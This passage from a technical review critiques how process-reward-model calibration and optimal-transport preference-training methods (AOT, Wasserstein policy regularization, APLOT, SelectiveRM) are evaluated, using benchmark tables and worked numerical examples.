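The measures in the table use the mean of the transport method's predicted distribution but the median of quantile regression's. The mean always has the lowest expected squared error, so this choice favours transport. Suppose that among similar partial solutions, 60% have a success rate of 0 and 40% have a rate of 0.8. A method that learns this distribution perfectly gets a Brier score of 0.154 if it reports the mean and 0.256 if it reports the median. The pinball comparison uses the same 11 quantiles from both methods, so it avoids this problem and is better evidence that the transport model learned a more accurate distribution than this baseline.

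The MATH500 figures include the questions that both methods trained on, which could favour the more flexible network. The AIME figures don't have this problem, but the language models nearly always fail on AIME. Any success rate $y$ between 0 and 1 satisfies $y^2\le y$, so a model that always predicts 0 has a Brier score no higher than the average success rate. The table compares the reported scores with this limit, calculated from the language models' success rates in Park and colleagues.

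| Language model | Success rate on AIME | Brier, raw | Brier, quantile regression | Brier, transport | Brier, always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.449 | 0.269 | 0.018 | at most 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 0.506 | 0.320 | 0.231 | at most 0.027 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 0.596 | 0.334 | 0.211 | at most 0.093 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.489 | 0.285 | 0.182 | at most 0.089 |
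| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 0.704 | 0.275 | 0.292 | at most 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.716 | 0.301 | 0.295 | at most 0.141 |

The limits are approximate, because longer solutions contribute more partial solutions to the Brier score. But the gaps are large, and for all six language models the transport method did worse than always predicting failure. Most of its improvement on AIME comes from being less overconfident than the raw scores. It still greatly overestimates the chance of success for five of the six models, with an ECE between 0.30 and 0.42.

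Llama-3.2-1B also has a large effect on the averages. Its Brier score fell by 96% on AIME, although a constant prediction could have done even better. Without this model, the average reduction on AIME is 60% for transport and 48% for quantile regression, which narrows the gap from 19 points to about 12. On MATH500, excluding it lowers the average reductions to 36% and 23%.

The linear baseline is also weaker than the method it represents. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of weights inside the reward model as well as its output layer. They report lower Brier scores than the transport method for every language model on both benchmarks, between 0.003 and 0.078 on AIME. The papers' raw scores differ (0.414 and 0.716 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME), so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they don't suggest that a transport map on a fixed reward model beats quantile regression with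 fine-tuning.

### The effect on sampling budgets

The sampling rule barely helps when it uses raw scores. With a maximum of 64 samples and a target of $C=0.99$, Park and colleagues found that it used an average of about one sample per question on MATH500. Qwen-2.5-7B then answered 79.9% of questions correctly, the same as with a single attempt. With calibrated scores, the rule used 23% of the maximum and the model answered 83.7% correctly, compared with 85.4% when every question got 64 samples. On AIME, the calibrated rule saved few samples because it used at least 91% of the maximum for every language model.

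Ma and colleagues report a similar change. As they raised $C$ from 0.5 to 0.999, the budget based on raw scores hardly changed and accuracy stayed flat. With the transport map, the budget covered much more of the possible range and accuracy rose with it. R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B came close to their best accuracy on MATH500 with about a tenth of the maximum budget, or six samples per question. Both papers still used the raw score to pick the final answer, so calibration affected only the number of candidates.

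More samples would usually raise accuracy even if the developer distributed them at random. A test of the allocation should therefore compare it with dividing the same total number of samples equally among the questions. Ma and colleagues compare it mainly with allocation based on raw scores, which never reaches the larger sample budgets. They also show that the transport map stays accurate when the rule uses high quantiles, while quantile regression's accuracy drops sharply on AIME above the 80% level. That comparison doesn't hold the number of samples fixed, so the transport map may have done better partly because it used more of them.

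### Weaker reward models

The researchers repeated the calibration tests with two other process reward models, ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B. The table shows the average change in Brier score relative to the raw scores. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Reward model | MATH500, transport | MATH500, quantile regression | AIME, transport | AIME, quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
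| ReasonEval | −18.0% | −21.4% | −43.8% | −36.3% |
| Shepherd | −5.8% | +15.8% | +52.2% | +62.4% |

For Qwen-2.5-7B's solutions on MATH500, the transport map worsened ReasonEval's Brier score from 0.143 to 0.216, while quantile regression left it almost unchanged at 0.142. With Shepherd on AIME, transport worsened the Brier score for four of the six language models, most of all for R1-Qwen-7B, where it rose from 0.172 to 0.466.

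Calibration can't recover information that the reward model lacks, as Ma and colleagues explain, but that doesn't fully account for the ReasonEval result. Qwen-2.5-7B solves about 80% of MATH500 problems, so always predicting 0.8 would give a Brier score of at most about 0.16. A method that does worse than that, on data that includes its own training set, has probably failed to train properly. Training two networks against each other can be unstable, and the researchers had to choose different learning rates and network sizes for different models.

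The Shepherd result on AIME seems to have more to do with the shift to harder questions. R1-Qwen-7B solves about 76% of MATH500 problems but only 14% of AIME problems, so a map trained on problems like those in MATH500 may overestimate success on AIME. Overestimates account for 97% of its Brier score on AIME.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, distinguish two sources of error. The reward model may be wrong about the language model that produced its training data, and a different language model may then solve the problems. They argue that optimal transport and quantile regression address only the second. Their method combines several reward predictions, giving more weight to those that best explain held-out completions and then shifting weight towards the lower ones. On reasoning problems combining text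 and images, they report that it consistently estimated the chance of success more accurately and made sampling many solutions more effective.

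## How do other preference-training methods use optimal transport?

Most preference-training methods that use optimal transport use it for purposes other than reproducing the spread of human judgments. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses it to push the rewards of preferred responses above those of rejected ones. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses it to keep a policy near its starting model. *APLOT* uses it to set margins for a pairwise reward model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes SelectiveRM, which uses it to leave out ratings that look wrong.

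| Method | What moves | Where it moves to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOT | Rewards of preferred responses | Rewards of rejected responses | Make the preferred rewards higher |
| Wasserstein Policy Regularization | The policy's next-token probabilities | The starting model's next-token probabilities | Limit how far the policy changes |
| APLOT | Preferred responses in a batch | Rejected responses in the same batch | Give each pair a margin |
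| SelectiveRM | Responses with their recorded ratings | Responses with their predicted ratings | Fit most ratings and ignore the rest |

Of the four methods, only SelectiveRM fits predictions to recorded judgments, and it treats some of the disagreement among them as noise.

### Raising one distribution above another

AOT, short for Alignment via Optimal Transport, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities supply the reward. Apart from a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt $x$, the reward for response $y$ is

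$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This log ratio is positive if training has made the response more likely. For each pair, DPO raises the preferred response's log ratio relative to the rejected response's.

AOT compares the two sets of log ratios as wholes. Let $U$ be the log ratio of a random preferred response and $V$ that of a random rejected one. $U$ has first-order stochastic dominance over $V$ if every quantile of $U$ is at least as high:

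$$Q_U(t)\ge Q_V(t)\quad\text{for all } t \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Dominance is a stronger condition than a higher average. A reward that is 0 half the time and 10 half the time has an average of 5, but it doesn't dominate a reward that is always 1, because its lower quantiles are 0.

To train a policy towards dominance, Melnyk and colleagues choose a convex function $h$ that is large when its input is negative, and minimise

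$$\int_0^1 h\big(Q_U(t)-Q_V(t)\big)\,dt$$

The argument for matching values in order, which gave the quantile formula for $W_r$, works for any convex function of the difference. The integral is therefore the lowest cost of transporting $U$ to $V$ when each move from $u$ to $v$ costs $h(u-v)$. For $n$ samples on each side, sorting both lists gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big)$$

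where $u_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values. Training sorts the lists at each step, then computes the gradient with the matching held fixed.

Suppose three preferred responses have log ratios of 0.5, 3 and 1, and the rejected responses to the same prompts have 2, 0 and 1. The sorted lists are 0.5, 1, 3 and 0, 1, 2, so the gaps are 0.5, 0 and 1, and the preferred set dominates. With $h(x)=\log(1+e^{-x})$, AOT's loss is 0.49. DPO compares the original pairs, whose gaps are −1.5, 3 and 0, and its loss is 0.81. The preferred set dominates even though the policy has moved towards the rejected response to the first prompt. AOT still pushes the two responses to that prompt apart, but less strongly than DPO does. DPO gives both a gradient weight of 0.82, while AOT gives the preferred one 0.38 and the rejected one 0.27.

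If the 3 were a 1.5, the sorted gaps would be 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and dominance would fail at the highest value. A hinge penalty, $h(x)=\max(-x,0)$, counts only the shortfall and averages 0.17. Melnyk and colleagues point out that this is the $W_1$ distance from the preferred rewards to the nearest distribution that dominates the rejected ones. The ordinary $W_1$ between the two lists is 0.33, because it also counts the gap at the lowest value, where the preferred set is ahead.

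A plain Wasserstein loss would be zero if preferred and rejected responses had identical rewards, even though a developer wants the preferred responses to score higher. AOT's logistic loss does not fit the rewards to a target distribution. It is 0.69 when the rewards are identical and keeps falling as the preferred rewards rise further above the rejected ones.

The method comes in two versions. The unpaired version needs only a collection of good responses and a collection of bad ones, which can answer different prompts. DPO's prompt-dependent term cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt, so in this version the order of the log ratios may not match the order of the rewards. The paired version computes $\log[\pi(y_+\mid x)/\pi(y_-\mid x)]$ for each pair, where $y_+$ is the preferred response and $y_-$ the rejected one. It then trains the policy so that the distribution of these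 values dominates the corresponding distribution under the starting model. The starting model's distribution stays fixed and serves as a lower bound.

With one pair per batch, both versions reduce to DPO, so any difference in results comes from sorting across the batch. Small batches bias the gradient, and Melnyk and colleagues prove only that the bias disappears as the number of samples grows. In their tests, scores rose with batch size up to 35 examples per GPU, the most their hardware allowed.

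Merlinite-7B was trained on more than 60,000 pairs. The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers on 805 questions. KTO and IPO also train the policy directly on preferences.

| Training | AlpacaEval (%) | Average of six other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 17.1 | 61.4 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 64.8 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 64.8 |
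| IPO | 27.7 | 63.9 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 65.0 |
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 64.8 |

In May 2024 this put the model among the best of its size on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, though that ranking is now outdated. With 805 questions, each AlpacaEval score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the unpaired version's 3.9-point lead over DPO is encouraging but not conclusive. On the other benchmarks, which cover subjects such as school science and arithmetic, AOT, DPO and KTO were practically tied.

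"Distributional" in the paper's title refers to the spread of rewards over prompts and responses. AOT doesn't use the spread of opinion about any one response, since each response enters training as simply preferred or rejected. For datasets with detailed ratings, the paper adds up each response's scores and splits the responses at the median, which discards the information that a target distribution would keep. AOT shows that a loss computed by sorting can train a 7-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight GPUs, but its benchmark scores don't show whether a model trained with such a loss predicts disagreement well.

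### Keeping a policy near its starting model

The usual KL penalty for each token $y$ (a word or part of a word) is a multiple of $\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$, where both probabilities depend on the text so far. Wasserstein Policy Regularization replaces this with a penalty that also depends on how similar the tokens are.

Na and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of a small cat. Suppose the starting model gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "kitten" and "table" 5% each. One policy swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and another swaps those of "cat" and "table". The KL divergence from the starting model is 2.46 for both. If the distance between "cat" and "kitten" is 0.2 and "table" is at a distance of 1 from both, $W_1$ is 0.17 for the first policy and 0.85 for the second.

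The cost of moving probability between two tokens is the straight-line distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network. These distances come from the starting model and stay fixed during training. The method uses Sinkhorn iterations to compute the entropy-regularised transport cost with $\varepsilon=0.01$.

PPO needs a penalty for each token that the policy writes, and the dual problem provides one. If $\phi_i$ is the optimal price of collecting a unit of probability at token $i$, it is also the rate at which the transport cost rises with $\pi(i)$. The reward for writing token $y_n$ at step $n$ therefore becomes

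$$R_n-\eta\,\phi_{y_n}$$

where $R_n$ is the ordinary reward, zero until the last token, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, ignoring the entropy term, choosing "kitten" over "cat" costs the first policy $0.2\eta$, and choosing "table" over "cat" costs the second policy $\eta$. The KL penalty makes the two choices equally expensive. (The printed formula for $\phi$ has a minus sign that contradicts the paper's own proof and would reward drift. It is probably a misprint, since the penalties measured in training rise with KL, with a correlation of 0.92.)

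The paper omits the rest of the transport cost, which it describes as constant with respect to the policy. Omitting it gives the right gradient for the current token, but the omitted part depends on the text so far, which the policy also chose. The new penalty therefore only approximately accounts for a token's effect on later steps, whereas the KL penalty averages to the exact divergence at every step.

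A full cost matrix for a vocabulary of this size would not fit in memory, so Na and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. They keep each token's distances to its 512 nearest neighbours and treat all other distances as infinite. At each step, they also keep only the 128 most likely tokens from each model, plus the token actually written, and put the remaining probability in one extra category, which leaves at most 258 outcomes.

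With infinite distances, the transport cost can also be infinite. If the policy assigns high probability to a token far from every token that is likely under the starting model, there may be no permitted route between them. Small constants in the calculation prevent division by zero, but the convergence theorem the paper cites requires a finite distance between every pair of tokens.

The main experiments trained Gemma-2B to summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) and to answer users helpfully (HH-RLHF). GPT-4 chose the better of two responses to each of 50 random prompts, and the researchers repeated this five times. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won and the spread across the five repetitions.

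| Penalty | TL;DR, against starting model | TL;DR, against reverse KL | HH-RLHF, against starting model | HH-RLHF, against reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.848 ± 0.021 | – | 0.828 ± 0.010 | – |
| Forward KL | 0.316 ± 0.026 | 0.040 ± 0.011 | 0.808 ± 0.048 | 0.564 ± 0.019 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.540 ± 0.024 | 0.204 ± 0.029 | 0.744 ± 0.031 | 0.424 ± 0.024 |
| α-divergence | 0.724 ± 0.031 | 0.304 ± 0.016 | 0.792 ± 0.047 | 0.524 ± 0.046 |
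| Total variation | 0.364 ± 0.039 | 0.052 ± 0.021 | 0.748 ± 0.038 | 0.376 ± 0.010 |
| χ² | 0.904 ± 0.026 | 0.540 ± 0.030 | 0.796 ± 0.039 | 0.344 ± 0.017 |
| Wasserstein | 0.924 ± 0.019 | 0.608 ± 0.029 | 0.852 ± 0.027 | 0.616 ± 0.039 |

The poor results for total variation, which is $W_1$ with all distances equal, may come from its penalty formula, so they don't prove that token distances matter. Suppose the starting model gives two tokens 50% each and the policy gives them 25% and 75%. The paper's formula for total variation gives the first token a penalty of 0.50 and the second a penalty of 0.17. Averaged over the policy's probabilities, these penalties equal the correct distance. But PPO normally treats a penalty as a fixed number, so the larger penalty discourages the first token, which the policy already uses too little. The printed formulas for all five alternatives to reverse KL have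 this fault in the example. If the training code uses them in the usual way, reverse KL is the only fair baseline in the table.

The Wasserstein penalty won about 61% of comparisons against reverse KL on both tasks. The ± figures cover the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses but not differences between training runs, which other results suggest could be large. On TL;DR, the win rate fell from 60.8% to 53.6% when the number of Sinkhorn iterations was raised from 10 to 30, even though more iterations should make the distance more accurate. Keeping 64 likely tokens instead of 128 gave 52.8%, and measuring distance by the angle between embeddings gave 64.4%. With the larger Gemma-7B, the win rate against reverse KL was only 53.2%. The method probably has some advantage over KL, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

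Training took only 2.5% longer, at 4.59 hours per 1,000 steps instead of 4.48. But peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes, mostly because of the stored distances.

Token distances may not be a good guide to meaning. Two digits may have similar embeddings even though swapping them makes an answer wrong, and a distance-based penalty would do little to discourage the swap. Na and colleagues report that their policy's ten most likely next tokens were closer together in meaning, but they measured closeness with token embeddings, the same kind of distance that the penalty uses. A separate similarity score for whole responses correlated only weakly with both penalties on TL;DR, at 0.22 for Wasserstein and 0.17 for KL. The gap was wider on HH-RLHF, at 0.17 for Wasserstein and 0.02 for KL.

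This method compares two distributions, but its target is a model's output rather than a population's judgments. The starting model supplies exact probabilities at every step, so there is no bias from having only a few ratings per item. The policy isn't meant to match the target, because it is also trained to increase the reward. The results support using distances to decide which departures from a distribution to tolerate, but they don't test the different problem of predicting ratings.

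### Setting margins for pairwise choices

A margin $\mu_i$ asks a Bradley–Terry reward model to give the preferred response a larger lead, by changing the loss for pair $i$ to

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i^+-r_i^--\mu_i)}}$$

where $r_i^+$ and $r_i^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. *APLOT* aims to give larger margins to pairs that the model finds hard to tell apart.

It compares every preferred response in a batch with every rejected one, including responses to other prompts. The cost of matching preferred response $i$ with rejected response $j$ is

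$$C_{ij}=\gamma S_{ij}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_i^+-r_j^-}}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two responses, computed from the reward model's hidden states, and $\gamma$ works best at about 0.5. The cost is high when the responses are similar and the model gives the preferred one little or no lead. An entropy-regularised transport plan $T$ then matches the two sets, and the margin is $\mu_i=\sum_jT_{ij}C_{ij}$.

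The transport plan works against the stated aim. It minimizes total cost, so it tends to pair a response with one that is easy to distinguish from it. Suppose a hard pair has a cost of 0.9, an easy pair has a cost of 0.2, and matching either preferred response with the other prompt's rejected response has a cost of 0.3. Without the entropy term, the lowest-cost plan swaps the rejected responses, so both pairs get a margin of 0.15 and the hard pair gets no extra attention.

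On four test sets, Gemma-2B reward models trained with APLOT on 40,000 pairs were 5.0 to 11.0 points more accurate than ordinary Bradley–Terry models. With 20% of the training labels randomly corrupted, APLOT averaged 76.2% accuracy over three test sets, compared with 72.4% for Bradley–Terry and 75.2% for the best other variant. Further training with APLOT raised the RewardBench score of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model from 92.5 to 94.4. A model trained with APLOT from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.1, slightly below the original Skywork model.

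A simpler version, PointMargin, sets the margin without transport, using $\mu_i=\sum_jC_{ij}$. It also learned faster than the baselines, though APLOT ended with higher validation accuracy. The difference between the two may come more from the size of the margins than from transport. Each row of the transport plan sums to one divided by the batch size, so if the formulas are taken literally, APLOT's margins can't exceed about 0.03 in a batch of 32, while PointMargin's can approach 32. Testing the effect of transport would require giving both versions the same average margin.

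Margins also distort predicted vote shares. When the training data includes every vote and 70% of raters prefer one response, adding a fixed margin of 1 to every vote raises the score difference that minimizes the loss from 0.85 to 1.43, and the predicted share from 70% to 81%. Margins can still help a reward model rank responses, which is what these benchmarks test, but a developer who wants to know how divided the raters are is better off without them.

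### Leaving some ratings unmatched

SelectiveRM trains a reward model on one rating per response. It represents each response by a fixed embedding $z_i$ from a pretrained model and compares every recorded rating $r_i$ with every predicted rating $\hat r_j$ at a cost of

$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

where $\ell$ is an ordinary prediction loss such as squared error. Matching each response with itself costs exactly the average of that loss. Transport can do better by comparing a rating with the prediction for a similar response. If two nearly identical responses have ratings of 1 and 5 and the model predicts 5 and 1, squared error is 16 but the transport cost is close to zero.

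Full transport has to match every rating, including mistaken ones. SelectiveRM therefore uses partial transport, which matches only a share $\kappa$ of the total mass. For $N$ responses, the plan $T$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}=\kappa,\qquad \sum_jT_{ij}\le\frac1N,\qquad \sum_iT_{ij}\le\frac1N$$

The inequalities let the plan leave out whatever has the highest transport cost. The purpose here is to drop ratings that disagree with those of similar responses, unlike in Frogner and colleagues' unbalanced version. In the paper's synthetic example, setting $\kappa$ to 0.6 excluded all the corrupted ratings.

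*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that SelectiveRM significantly outperforms earlier methods for noisy labels on several benchmarks. It also gives a theoretical argument that, with full transport, the model's error on the true ratings is at most the transport cost plus a term for label noise, and that partial transport can shrink both terms. The partial-transport bound covers only the responses that the plan keeps, not the ones it drops. The full-transport bound assumes that $\ell$ obeys the triangle inequality, which squared error does not. The squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, but the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

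Dropping unusual ratings is a serious problem for a developer who wants to predict disagreement. Suppose the model gives the same prediction for ten very similar responses, and seven raters approve while three reject. With squared error and full matching, the best prediction is 0.7. With $\kappa=0.7$, the plan can leave the three rejections unmatched, so the best prediction is 1 and the loss is zero. That is correct if the three raters misclicked, but if they wanted something different from the other seven, SelectiveRM has discarded their preferences, just as a majority label would.

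The choice of $\kappa$ therefore depends on how much of the disagreement is error, which may not be clear from the data alone. The researchers estimated noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags probable labeling errors. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a dataset of human preferences. A flag can mark a mistake or a real difference in taste. Zhang and colleagues found that differences in taste are a common cause of disagreement, so setting $\kappa$ from these estimates could remove many of the judgments that a target distribution is meant to preserve.
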